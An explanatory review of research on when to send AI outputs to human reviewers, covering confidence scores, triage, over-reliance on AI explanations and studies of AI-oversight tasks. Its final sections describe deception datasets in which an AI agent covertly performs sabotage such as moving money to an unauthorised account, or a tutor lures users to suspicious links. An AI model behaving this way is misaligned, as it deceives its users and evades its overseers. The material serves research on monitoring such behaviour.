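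*Risk Is Not Review Value* includes a benchmark in which the riskiest answers were also harder to repair. It has 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong. No people reviewed the answers, and an error counted as repairable only if a fixed rule could recover the right answer from the evidence. When answers were ranked by a score for their risk of being wrong, a queue of 144 contained about 142 errors, a lift of almost 2. Only about 43 of those errors (30%) were repairable, compared with 44% of all the errors in the benchmark. A random queue of the same size would have contained about 32 repairable errors, so the lift for repairable errors was only about 1.3.

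Another ranking multiplied the same risk score by estimates of how repairable and how serious each error was. It found hardly any more wrong answers, but about 102 of them were repairable. Most of the difference came from the type of error. A wrong number can be corrected from the table it came from, while a claim that overstates its scope may have no single correct rewording. The ranking left every overstated claim of this kind unreviewed. When errors were weighted by seriousness, the ones it left unreviewed also added up to more harm, because the most serious types were hard to repair.

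### When a single output is worth reviewing

Teams without a fixed review budget can decide output by output. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a rule for fields that software reads from invoices, bank statements and similar documents. The paper is theoretical and reports no data. Let q be the probability that a field is right, L the loss if a wrong one is used, c the cost of a review, and r the probability that the field is still wrong afterwards. Accepting the field has an expected loss of (1 − q)L. Reviewing it has an expected loss of c + rL. Review is therefore the better choice when

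q < 1 − r − c/L.

Suppose that a review costs $4 and leaves 3% of fields wrong. If an error costs $200, staff should review every field with less than a 95% chance of being right. If an error costs $20, the threshold is 77%. If an error costs only $4, the threshold is negative, and no field is worth reviewing. When error costs differ between fields, a single confidence threshold will be wrong for some of them.

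Lonkar treats r as a constant and notes that a practical version may have to allow for errors introduced during review. The correction and spoiling rates do this. A field that is right with probability q is wrong after review with probability (1 − q)(1 − k) + qs. With that in place of r, the rule becomes

q < (k − c/L) ÷ (k + s).

If review is free, this reduces to the earlier condition that queue precision must exceed s/(k + s), applied to one output. For the reviewer who fixes 80% of errors and spoils 10% of correct answers, the threshold for a $200 error is 87%.

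Unlike a ranking, this rule needs calibrated scores. A calibrated score with an AUC near 0.5 gives almost every output a probability close to the average, so the rule usually sends either all of them to review or none. The next table uses the normal-curve model with an error rate of 10%, a review cost of $4, and Lonkar's constant r, again set at 3%.

| AUC | Probability of being right, middle 90% of outputs | Share to review if an error costs $200 | Share to review if an error costs $20 |
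|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 87% to 92% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 84% to 94% | 97% | 0.2% |
| 0.8 | 66% to 99% | 55% | 11% |

At an AUC of 0.55, the score leads to the same decisions as the average error rate alone, unless the threshold is near 90%. In that case, reviewing and accepting an output have nearly the same expected loss. For nine outputs in ten, the better choice reduces the expected loss by at most about 3% of the loss from an error.

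Weak scores can still help when reviewers are scarce. If an error costs $200, all 1,000 outputs are worth reviewing, but a team with time for only 100 must choose which ones. Even scores with an AUC of 0.55 improve that choice if the break-even condition holds.

### Ranking by the difference between model and human

Confidence estimates how likely the model is to be wrong, but not how likely a person is to be right. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right on one item, and a person has a 55% chance. On a second item, the model has an 85% chance and the person has a 98% chance. A queue that puts low-confidence items first gives the person the first item, which lowers expected accuracy on that item by 5 percentage points. Giving the person the second item instead would raise expected accuracy on that item by 13 points.

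*Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) proves that this holds generally when a person's answer replaces the model's. For any given model, the best policy hands over the items where the model's expected loss exceeds the person's by the most, until the budget runs out or the difference reaches zero. Once the difference falls below zero, handing over more items makes the results worse, so the best policy may leave some of the budget unused. Ranking by confidence is equally good only if the difference rises steadily as confidence falls.

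The proof assumes that both expected losses are known. They aren't known for new items, so Okati and colleagues train another model to imitate the best policy. They tested the method on 24,783 tweets that people had labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither, and on 10,000 images of galaxies. On both datasets it had a lower error rate than the alternatives, including one that uses confidence to choose which items go to people. The methods also train the model in different ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the ranking. It also favours people, because the human answers came from the same labellers whose majority choice set the "right" label.

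*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) reports an earlier test, in which doctors and an algorithm diagnosed diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the back of the eye. The right answer was a grade that several doctors had agreed on after discussion. Individual doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the algorithm about 4%. Dividing the images between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5%, even though only about 5% of the images were ones that doctors were less likely than the algorithm to get wrong.

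To divide the images, Raghu and colleagues trained one network to predict the algorithm's errors and another to predict the doctors', then ranked images by the difference. Ranking only by the algorithm's uncertainty also did better than doctors alone or the algorithm alone, but by less. Uncertainty could pick out 35% of the images on which the algorithm made no mistakes, and the difference in predicted errors could pick out 44%. Ranking by the true difference, which nobody would have in practice, did much better than either. Some of the improvement came from additional opinions rather than better routing, because doctors freed from the images the algorithm took gave more opinions on the rest.

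### Low confidence also means harder for doctors

In *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* (MICCAI 2024), Konuk, Welch and colleagues measured how human accuracy changes with model confidence. Sixty-six doctors assessed ultrasound examinations of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients, with about 14 doctors assessing each case. The correct diagnoses came from laboratory examination of the tissue. Both the doctors and the models made more errors as the model's certainty fell, but the models' error rate rose faster, so the doctors were more accurate below some level of certainty.

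Every combination of model and doctors did better than either alone when the share of cases sent to doctors was well chosen. On images from unfamiliar ultrasound machines, the combined F1 score, which balances missed cancers against false alarms, was about 4% higher than for doctors or models alone, and the doctors read only a quarter of the cases. Beyond a certain share, which Konuk and colleagues call a "sweet spot", sending more cases to doctors lowered performance because the model was more accurate than the doctors on those additional cases.

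The AUC for separating the models' right and wrong diagnoses ranged from 0.73 to 0.80 on patients from the hospitals and machines used in training, but the method with the highest AUC did not produce the best combined system. It had the least accurate classifier and worked best when doctors took 40% of cases. A method with an AUC of 0.74 and a more accurate classifier gave the best combined result, with doctors taking only 5% of cases. The test set had only 278 cases, and the study reported results at whichever share of cases sent to doctors worked best for each method, so a share fixed in advance would probably do somewhat worse. Konuk and colleagues also warn that a threshold chosen at one set of hospitals may not suit another.

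### Reviewers' beliefs and rare errors

A reviewer's correction rate depends partly on how long the reviewer looks, which in turn depends on how many errors the reviewer expects. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, adapts a model from the theory of search. If a draft contains an error, a reviewer who checks for V minutes finds it with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average number of minutes needed to find an error. Let C be the cost in minutes of an error that gets through, and R the time to repair one that the reviewer finds. If a share π of drafts are wrong, the checking time that minimises total cost is

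V = κ × ln(π/π₀), where π₀ = κ ÷ (C − R).

If π is below π₀, checking takes more time than it saves. Lijo's example sets κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 minutes and C at 10 hours, which makes π₀ 0.85%. A draft from a random sample with 10% errors should then get about 12 minutes of checking, and one from a queue with 17% errors should get 15. The queue has 1.7 times the error rate of the random sample, but because its drafts get longer checks, reviewers find only about 1.45 times as many errors per minute. A reviewer who believes the queue's error rate is 10% checks each draft for 12 minutes and misses 1.7 times as many errors as one who knows it is 17%.

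Lijo tested how reviewers' beliefs change their effort, using AI models instead of people as the reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed drafts of financial briefs, each containing nine figures, and could look up the true figures one at a time. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures saved time on average when more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong. When told the true error rate, the model nearly always checked either everything or nothing. At a rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three reviews out of four, and at 10% or more it checked all nine figures in every review.

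In another part of the experiment, 12 of 40 drafts (30%) were wrong. The model found all 12 errors when told the true rate, but when told the rate was 3%, it made 7.2 fewer lookups per draft on average and missed 9 of them. Also telling it to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. The model corrected the error whenever it looked up a figure that exposed it, so it corrected fewer errors entirely because it checked less. The study used a single model given explicit costs, so it shows little about how much people would reduce their checking.

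Most of the evidence on people comes from searches for rare targets. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people missed four times as large a share of the targets when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. Untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets when at most a tenth of images contain one, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar results for radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, and describes the problem as hard to reduce.

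Knowing the true rate does not remove the effect. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students classified blood cells as cancerous or not after being told what share of each block was cancerous. When the share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because the average student missed more than half. As the share of cancerous cells rose, students missed fewer of them but raised more false alarms.

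If checking text works the same way, a queue with more errors should raise both the correction rate and the spoiling rate. The higher correction rate would partly offset the greater difficulty of low-confidence errors. These effects may be small for a weak confidence score. An AUC of 0.6 raises the share of wrong outputs in the queue only from 10% to 17%, and most of these experiments compared much larger differences.

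Managers can also mix items with known answers into reviewers' work and give feedback on them, without changing which outputs they review. Epping and colleagues tested this in a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, where 20% of the images to be labelled showed cancerous cells. Labellers missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the feedback images were cancerous than when only 20% were. However, the method may also increase false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews earlier research in which bursts of common targets with feedback helped people find rare ones but also increased false alarms. In a review queue, this would mean that reviewers spoiled more right answers.

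## Fact-checking at Google DeepMind: a case where routing by confidence helped

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, tested whether people could improve on an AI fact-checker that was more accurate than they were. The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences and the people on 80.6%. Using the people's answers for the 15% of sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

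### The sentences, the AI rater and the human raters

The test used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as correct.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on fact-checks that people had written out step by step. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out relevant quotations, explained what they implied for each claim and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. The outputs up for review were these verdicts, not the chatbot's sentences, so calling a true sentence inaccurate was as much an error as calling a false one accurate.

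The team measured the AI rater's confidence by running it 50 times on each sentence. They discarded runs that failed an automatic format check, which left an average of about 33 per sentence. The majority verdict became the AI's answer, and the share of remaining runs that agreed with it became the confidence. Because there were only two possible verdicts, confidence couldn't fall below 0.5.

The human raters were 475 people recruited through Prolific, a website that supplies paid study participants. The pool was screened for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. The raters researched the sentences online without seeing the AI's work, and about five or six people rated each sentence. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority answer for each sentence raised accuracy to 80.6% according to the main text, or 84.7% according to the appendix, both below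 the AI's 87.7%.

### What routing gained

Jain and colleagues calculated the combined accuracy at a range of confidence thresholds and chose 0.62, one of a few that tied for the highest accuracy. They then replaced the AI's verdicts with people's majority answers on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or less. The last row of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Sentences | Number | AI accuracy | Human accuracy (majority answer) |
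|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |
| Confidence 0.62 or less | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Confidence above 0.62 | 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% |

Routing helped because people were 10.8 percentage points more accurate than the AI on the 280 sentences (p = 0.006). Compared with the full set, accuracy on these sentences was 9 points lower for people and 27 points lower for the AI.

People judged about 200 of the 280 sentences correctly and the AI about 169, so routing cut the total number of wrong verdicts from about 236 to 205. The human majority made about 80 of the remaining errors, and the AI made the other 125 on higher-confidence sentences that nobody checked. Even if the human raters had judged all 280 sentences correctly, accuracy would have risen only to 93.5%.

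Routing by confidence gained 30 correct verdicts, whereas sending people a random 280 sentences would have lost about 20. The AI would have been right on about 246 of the random sentences and the human majority on about 226, so accuracy would have dropped from 87.7% to about 86.7%. With the appendix's figure for human accuracy, the drop would be about half as large, but still at least 8 correct verdicts.

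The 280 sentences needed about 1,540 ratings, at 5.5 per sentence. Raters in this experiment averaged 25 ratings an hour, so each extra correct verdict took roughly two hours of human work, and more if low-confidence sentences take longer than average to rate.

### The AUC behind the result

Jain and colleagues do not report an AUC for the AI's confidence, but the capture rate at one review budget can be calculated from their figures. The AI made about 236 errors, and about 111 of them were among the 280 sentences in the review queue. Reviewing 14.6% of the sentences therefore caught 47% of the errors, a lift of 3.2. The AI was wrong on 39.5% of the sentences in the queue, compared with 12.3% of all sentences.

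One point on the curve isn't enough to determine the AUC. If the score only separated sentences above the threshold from those below it, the AUC would be 0.68. But the score also varied within each group, and the published chart shows accuracy rising with confidence. If accuracy rises steadily, the AUC must be between 0.68 and 0.89. The normal-curve model gives 0.80, which is a reasonable guess.

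The same model gives a rough estimate of how much discrimination this task needed. If human accuracy falls in a straight line from 80.6% on a random sample to 71.3% on the actual queue as the share of AI errors rises, people match the AI when about 23% of the verdicts in the queue are wrong. At this budget, reaching that share requires a lift of 1.9 and an AUC of about 0.65. If human accuracy starts at 84.7% instead, the break-even AUC is about 0.59. Below the break-even AUC, routing the same number of sentences would have lowered overall accuracy, even though the queue would still have held more errors than a random sample, because the AI was more accurate than the people on average.

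Sending more sentences to people would also have reduced the gain, because the AI was more accurate than the raters on the additional sentences. For a range of thresholds below 0.74, combined accuracy was still higher than the AI's own but lower than its peak. Combined accuracy fell in the same way when the doctors reading ovarian ultrasounds took on too many cases.

### Showing raters the AI's work

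The AI rater's verdicts were wrong 39.5% of the time on the sentences it was unsure about. It had already searched the web for each of these sentences, and discarding that work seems wasteful. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's 2025 account of its safety plans, had warned that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it.

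Jain and colleagues split a pool of raters into ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without help, and another saw two opposing AI arguments, as in a debate. The rest saw one or more of the AI's searches and their results, the quotations it had selected as evidence, its reasoning, its verdict, and its confidence. The results below are for individual raters on the 280 low-confidence sentences. The 45% and the numbers of AI errors fixed and right verdicts spoiled are calculated from the accuracies.

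| Shown to raters | Accuracy where AI was right | Accuracy where AI was wrong | Overall accuracy | AI errors fixed | Right AI verdicts spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% | 68 | 49 |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% | 71 | 35 |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% | 50 | 24 |

Raters who saw the reasoning and verdict agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. They replaced only half as many correct verdicts with wrong ones as unassisted raters did, but they also corrected about 18 fewer errors. Where the AI was wrong, even raters who saw its full output, including a confidence marked "low", also did significantly worse than unassisted raters, as did those who saw only the verdict and confidence. Showing the verdict alone had a similar effect, but it was not statistically significant.

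Raters who saw only the search results and quoted evidence did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. The quotations appear to have mattered most, because raters who saw only the search results were right 68.7% of the time, barely more than with no help. The debate group scored lowest, at 64.9%. Its members had twice as much to read as any other group and may have ignored most of it.

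The harm from showing a verdict depends on what share of the verdicts in the queue are wrong. If the accuracies in the table held in other queues, raters would do better with the full output than with evidence alone whenever fewer than about 26% of verdicts were wrong, as in a random sample, where 12% are. Better selection by confidence puts a larger share of wrong answers in the queue, which makes it riskier to show reviewers the AI's answer.

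The evidence for this ranking of displays is weaker than the table suggests. Of the nine forms of help tested, only the display of search results and evidence raised overall accuracy significantly above the unassisted group's (p = 0.023), and one result at that level out of nine is only moderately convincing. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between evidence alone and the full output. The evidence for over-reliance is stronger, with p below 0.001 for the full output.

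Over-reliance persisted when raters were paid for accuracy. In a further test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse than unassisted raters on sentences the AI had got wrong.

### Practice removed the benefit of assistance

To combine evidence with majority voting, Jain and colleagues recruited another 264 raters, including people who had taken part before. These raters saw the evidence, and their majority answer was right on 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences. Routing those sentences to them gave a combined accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for the original unassisted raters.

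Some of those two points probably came from practice. In a third round, the researchers tested assisted and unassisted raters side by side, both drawn from a pool that had gained fact-checking experience. Unassisted individuals were right on 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences, up from 67.3% in the second round. Using their majority answer for those sentences gave a combined accuracy of 90.3%, and showing raters evidence raised it only to 90.5%. Individual accuracy was 70.0% when raters saw the AI's full output and its confidence, significantly worse than with no help.

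Routing itself helped more consistently, beating the AI alone in every round. Even with raters who saw the full output, combined accuracy reached 88.9%. Whether to add evidence depends more on the reviewers and how much time they have, because every form of help slowed raters down and evidence was among the slowest.

### What a reviewer of a flagged item should see

These results favour showing reviewers the flagged item and the passages needed to check it, with links to their sources, but leaving out the model's verdict, explanation and confidence. In this experiment, a program checked that each quotation appeared word for word in the search results. The quotations could still be irrelevant or one-sided, and raters were warned of that.

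*Show me the evidence* (2026), another experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, also found that evidence mattered most to participants, whether or not they saw an explanation. But its results on explanations were more favourable. Participants found them useful for spotting where the AI might be unreliable. According to a summary in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), showing explanations led to no more over-reliance than showing none, and people often used the evidence to see through persuasive but misleading explanations. Both experiments support putting the sources first, and an explanation may do little harm when the reader checks it against them.

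Some reviewers have to see the model's answer, such as someone checking a figure that the model copied from a report. Where the task allows it, reviewers could give their own answer before seeing the model's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which asking people to commit to a decision before seeing AI advice reduced over-reliance, though they did not test this themselves.

### How far the result carries

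The researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 using the same 1,918 sentences on which they measured the gain, which tends to overstate the gain. The reported significance of the gain over AI alone (p = 0.012) does not account for that choice. The bias is probably small, since many nearby thresholds also gave a gain, and in the third round the best thresholds for different kinds of help fell between 0.62 and 0.72. But every round reused the same sentences and confidence scores, so no threshold was fixed in advance and then tested on new material.

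The study also covers only one task, one AI rater and one pool of online workers. Fact-checking one sentence at a time suits routing by confidence, because a person with a search engine can often settle a question on which the AI's repeated runs disagree. A stronger AI rater might leave few sentences on which online workers do better, while expert reviewers might do better on many more. Measuring the AI's confidence took 50 runs per sentence, and a score that needed less compute might not have distinguished its errors from its correct ratings as well. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) has since tested routing by confidence on a broader set of tasks, with a different model and human raters from the same recruitment site.

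## Oversight tasks in 2026: better-than-chance confidence and almost no gain

Routing helped in the fact-checking experiment because people were more accurate than the AI on the sentences it was least sure about. Rishub Jain, the first author of that paper, has since led two studies of a broader set of tasks resembling AI oversight, such as judging whether an assistant is deceiving its user. Across the tasks as a whole, confidence separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones better than chance in both studies, but routing by confidence gained less than one percentage point over the AI alone.

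### Four more right answers out of 952

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Yuzheng Xu and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, with 420 people from Prolific on 1,886 questions from nine datasets. The questions covered expert-level science, puzzles, long reading passages, facts that take a web search to find, and transcripts that might contain deception. GPT-5-mini got 98% of one dataset right, which left people almost nothing to correct, so the researchers tested routing on the other eight.

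They ran GPT-5-mini 20 times on each question and took the most common answer. The confidence score for that answer was the average confidence the model stated in the runs that gave it. They used 40% of the questions to calibrate this score and to choose the thresholds below which a human answer would replace the AI's. Each dataset had its own threshold, except that the three deception datasets shared one. They used the remaining 952 questions for testing.

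GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly, and the majority answer of up to three people was correct on 49.9%. The best routing rules reached 69.3%, which is four more correct answers than GPT-5-mini alone. Three of the four were on FACTS Search, which consists of web-search questions, and one was on graduate-level science. These rules gained nothing on the other six datasets.

A perfect router, which picks a right answer whenever either side has one, would have reached 77.8%. The table divides the test questions by who was right.

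| Who was right | Questions | Share | AI's average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 390 | 41.0% | 0.81 |
| Only the AI | 266 | 27.9% | 0.77 |
| Only the people | 85 | 8.9% | 0.65 |
| Neither | 211 | 22.2% | 0.52 |

Routing can gain only on the 85 questions that people got right and the AI got wrong, and it can lose only on the 266 that the AI got right and people got wrong. It sent people 9 of the 85. The net gain was four, so routing must also have replaced about five of the AI's right answers with wrong ones.

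Xu and colleagues attribute the small gain partly to confidence, which they describe as similarly distributed across right and wrong answers. Their averages don't quite support that description. They work out at 0.79 for the AI's right answers and 0.56 for its wrong ones, a clear difference. The best of their confidence measures also had an AUC of 0.81 on 191 questions from all eight datasets. (That figure is probably inflated, because a score that is merely lower on the hardest dataset will rank many errors correctly.)

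The difference that matters for routing is narrower. Confidence was 0.77 on questions that only the AI got right and 0.65 on questions that only the people got right. It was lowest on questions that neither got right, so if people review the least confident answers first, they start with questions they can't answer either. Even a single threshold chosen in hindsight on the test questions would have reached only 69.5%.

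The study was too small to show whether the gain of 0.4 points is real. Xu and colleagues calculate that if the true effect were that size, a study like theirs would detect it 5.4% of the time, barely above the 5% false positive rate of a test at the usual significance level. They had calculated that they needed 1,500 questions, assuming routing would gain as much as it had in fact-checking, but they had only 952 left after calibration. The result is compatible with a small loss as well as a modest gain.

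### A queue with twice the errors and no benefit

Xu and colleagues wanted to study the questions on which people seemed most likely to help, so they took the 10% with the lowest confidence in each dataset, or 20% in a collection of puzzles. These included 122 test questions. GPT-5-mini got 62% of those wrong, twice its overall error rate of 31%, so the selection did find errors. But individual people without help were right on only 28.4% of the same questions, compared with 37.7% for the AI.

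The break-even rule for fallible reviewers, s/(k + s), explains the loss. The correction rate k and the spoiling rate s can both be calculated from the published results. The last row of the table comes from a separate group of people who saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

| Questions and human answers | AI wrong | Correction rate | Spoiling rate | Share wrong needed to break even |
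|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 952, majority | 31% | 29% | 41% | 59% |
| Low-confidence 122, majority | 62% | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| Low-confidence 122, one person | 62% | 19% | 57% | 75% |
| Low-confidence 122, one person with AI suggestions | 62% | 25% | 39% | 61% |

Replacing the AI's answers on all 122 questions with one unaided person's would correct about 15 errors and introduce 26 new ones. Using the majority answer would correct 19 and introduce 22. Using answers from people with AI suggestions would produce a net gain of less than one correct answer.

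People also found the low-confidence questions harder than average. The AI's accuracy was 31 points lower on these questions than across all questions, and the human majority's was 15 points lower. The majority was still slightly less accurate than the AI on them, because it was 19 points less accurate across all questions. In the fact-checking experiment, that overall gap was only 7 points.

The researchers chose these 122 questions within each dataset, so a single ranking across all the datasets would have produced a different queue. It would probably have included more questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of extremely hard academic questions on which GPT-5-mini was wrong 81% of the time and the human majority 88%. The queue would then have contained more errors, but many would have been on questions too hard for the reviewers.

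Selection within datasets also combines queues with very different AI error rates. On FACTS Search, the AI was wrong on 70% of the 20 low-confidence questions, compared with 13% of questions overall. The majority answer was right on 9 of the 20, and the AI was right on 6. On the deception tasks, the AI was wrong on only 3 of the 17 low-confidence transcripts, a lower rate than on all the deception transcripts. These counts are small, and Xu and colleagues also report inconsistent tie-breaking on 14 questions, which they could not correct without changing the subset and collecting new answers.

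### Near-chance confidence on deception tasks

The three deception datasets consist of conversations and work logs. In SHADE-Arena, an AI agent does routine office work and may also carry out a hidden harmful task, such as moving money to an unauthorised account. In Hidden Agenda, a tutor may try to get the user to click a suspicious link or reveal someone's email address. In Web of Lies, an assistant may argue for a false answer. People and GPT-5-mini judged whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious.

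Xu and colleagues tried 39 versions of the confidence score on these tasks, some of them recalibrated, and none had an AUC above 0.523. Routing by a score like that amounts to sending people a random sample. The human majority was right on 66% of the test transcripts and the AI on 73%, so routing 100 transcripts at random would lose about eight right answers.

These were also the tasks where a good router could have improved accuracy most. They made up a fifth of the test questions but a third of the 85 questions that only people got right. On SHADE-Arena, a perfect router would have raised accuracy by 22 points. People were better at spotting frauds familiar from everyday life, while the AI caught more of the sabotage hidden in routine operations, such as a wrong payment amount.

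The near-chance AUC is less certain than it might seem from the number of methods tested. Most of the methods need the model's individual runs, which the researchers had for only 30 of the 306 transcripts. The one score they had for every transcript had an AUC of 0.51, but that figure pools three datasets, and GPT-5-mini's error rate was about three times as high on SHADE-Arena as on the other two. Confidence could therefore separate right from wrong verdicts within a dataset and still have a near-chance AUC when the three are pooled.

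Some of the model's apparent errors may also be errors in the labels. Xu and colleagues labelled a SHADE-Arena transcript as deceptive only if the agent completed its hidden task. An agent that tried and failed therefore counts as harmless, and a model that confidently calls its behaviour suspicious is marked wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), the second of the two studies, describes a SHADE-Arena transcript in which the agent had leaked data, as the model said, even though the label implied that the model was wrong.

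For another model, Qwen3.5-9B, agreement among five answers had an AUC of 0.56 within SHADE-Arena, only a little better than chance. All five answers were the same on 62% of the transcripts, so most of the scores were tied at the top.

### Opportunity and risk

Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes. They considered more than forty benchmarks and rejected several because models already did too well on them. One was a test of finding hidden backdoors in code, on which the screening model scored 96%. They kept 3,957 items, with tasks such as judging whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, whether an assistant's message is deceptive, or which of two replies a user preferred. In July and August 2026, 416 people from Prolific made 35,613 judgements, some with AI assistance and some without.

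The majority answer of three unaided people was right on 62.5% of items, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. To see what routing could gain, Shi and colleagues define opportunity as the share of all items on which the people are right and the model is wrong, and risk as the share on which the reverse is true.

| | Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 65.3% | 63.4% |
| Opportunity | 12.7% | 13.2% |
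| Risk | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| Perfect router | 78.0% | 76.6% |

A router's accuracy is the model's accuracy, plus the part of the opportunity it sends to people, minus the part of the risk it sends to them. Its largest possible gain over the model or the people, whichever is more accurate, is the smaller of opportunity and risk, which is 12.7 points for Sonnet.

A second model would have been a less useful partner for Sonnet than people were. On the held-out test items, a perfect choice between Sonnet's answers and people's answers would have been right 79.1% of the time, compared with 74.9% for a perfect choice between the answers of Sonnet and Gemini, which made many of the same mistakes.

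Conditions for routing were also much better than in the first study. Dividing opportunity by Sonnet's error rate gives a correction rate of 37%, and dividing risk by its accuracy gives a spoiling rate of 24%. At these rates, review breaks even when 39% of the reviewed answers are wrong, and 35% are wrong in a random sample. If people were equally good at all levels of confidence, almost any useful score should have produced a gain.

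Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, calibration method and model-human pairing. For each, they kept the routing rule that did best on the test items, which favours routing. Routing was still 0.3 points less accurate, on average, than the model alone or the people alone, whichever was better.

That average is harsh because it gives a combination tested on 58 items the same weight as one tested on 1,227, and because the comparison assumes that a team knows in advance whether people or the model will do better on each dataset. When results were pooled by item for unaided people, with agreement among five answers as the confidence score, the best rules gained about 0.9 points over either model alone. These gains were statistically significant, but a perfect router would have gained 12 or 13 points on the same items.

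Nearly all of Sonnet's gain came from two datasets. Routing raised its accuracy from 81% to about 86% on FACTS Search and by about 1.5 points on questions about cultural knowledge. Gemini was already right on 89% of the FACTS Search questions, and routing added almost nothing there. These results and the fact-checking experiment suggest that routing by confidence suits questions a person can settle by looking something up, as long as the model still gets enough of them wrong.

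### Why an AUC near 0.7 was not enough

The models' stated confidence had an AUC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. Under the normal curves, if people use a score with an AUC of 0.73 to choose a fifth of the items for review, 63% of the answers they review would be wrong. With the correction and spoiling rates above, they would fix errors on 4.6% of all items and spoil right answers on 1.7%, for a gain of 2.9 points. The pooled gain was about a third of that. The comparison is rough because the pooled results use agreement among answers instead of stated confidence, but the shortfall is large.

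The calculation wrongly assumes that people are equally accurate at all levels of model confidence. AUC compares the items the model gets right with those it gets wrong, but routing depends on how the items that only people get right compare with those that only the model gets right. When both or neither are right, the choice between their answers doesn't affect accuracy. Okati and colleagues proved that the best policy therefore ranks items by the difference between model and human performance.

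With a perfect AUC, the review queue could hold every error and no right answers. People could not replace right answers with wrong ones, and the review would achieve the full possible gain. With an AUC near 0.7, the queue holds both errors and right answers. Some of the errors are on questions that people also get wrong, and some of the right answers are on questions that were hard for the model and that people often get wrong.

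Whether sending uncertain items to people helps depends on the task. Shi and colleagues looked at items on which at most three of Sonnet's five answers agreed. On the cultural questions, only the people were right on 33 of these items and only Sonnet on 17. On a set of reasoning tasks, the counts were 11 for the people and 17 for Sonnet. Sending these items to people would have improved accuracy on the cultural questions and reduced it on the reasoning tasks.

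Many of the errors that people could have fixed never reached them because the model was confident. On 39 unsafe household tasks, people correctly said that the robot should refuse, while Sonnet gave the opposite answer all five times. The routing rule used the model's answer when confidence was tied, so those corrections were lost. Across all the household tasks, Sonnet was right 78.3% of the time and routing reached only about 79%, while using the human answers alone would have reached 84.7%.

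Fitted rules could send even fewer items to people. With Gemini, a threshold fitted on training items sent people only 54 of 3,163 test items and used 15 of the 418 available corrections. A rule based on logistic regression, which predicted separately whether the model and the people would be right, never chose the people. These rules could hardly do damage, but they used few of the human answers that the researchers had paid for.

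The AUCs of 0.73 and 0.68 may overstate how well confidence works on a single task. They appear to pool items from several datasets, and part of a pooled AUC can come from telling hard datasets from easy ones. That part doesn't help a team with one stream of similar items.

### Assistance made people repeat the models' mistakes

Both studies also tested whether AI assistance could make people more useful. Shi and colleagues showed one group up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order, with reasons but no stated confidence. For another group, Gemini divided each task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. The table gives the accuracy of the majority answer. The values for items the model got right are calculated from the published differences.

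| Human answers | All items | Where the model was wrong | Where the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | 76% |
| With Sonnet's candidate answers | 61.7% | 20.6% | 84% |
| Unaided, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | 78% |
| With Gemini's smaller questions | 64.5% | 21.8% | 89% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the models' errors. With Sonnet's suggestions, the share of items where human review could improve on the model's answer fell from 12.7% to about 7%. People also changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. A router can prevent those mistakes by keeping the model's answer, but it can't recover corrections that people didn't make.

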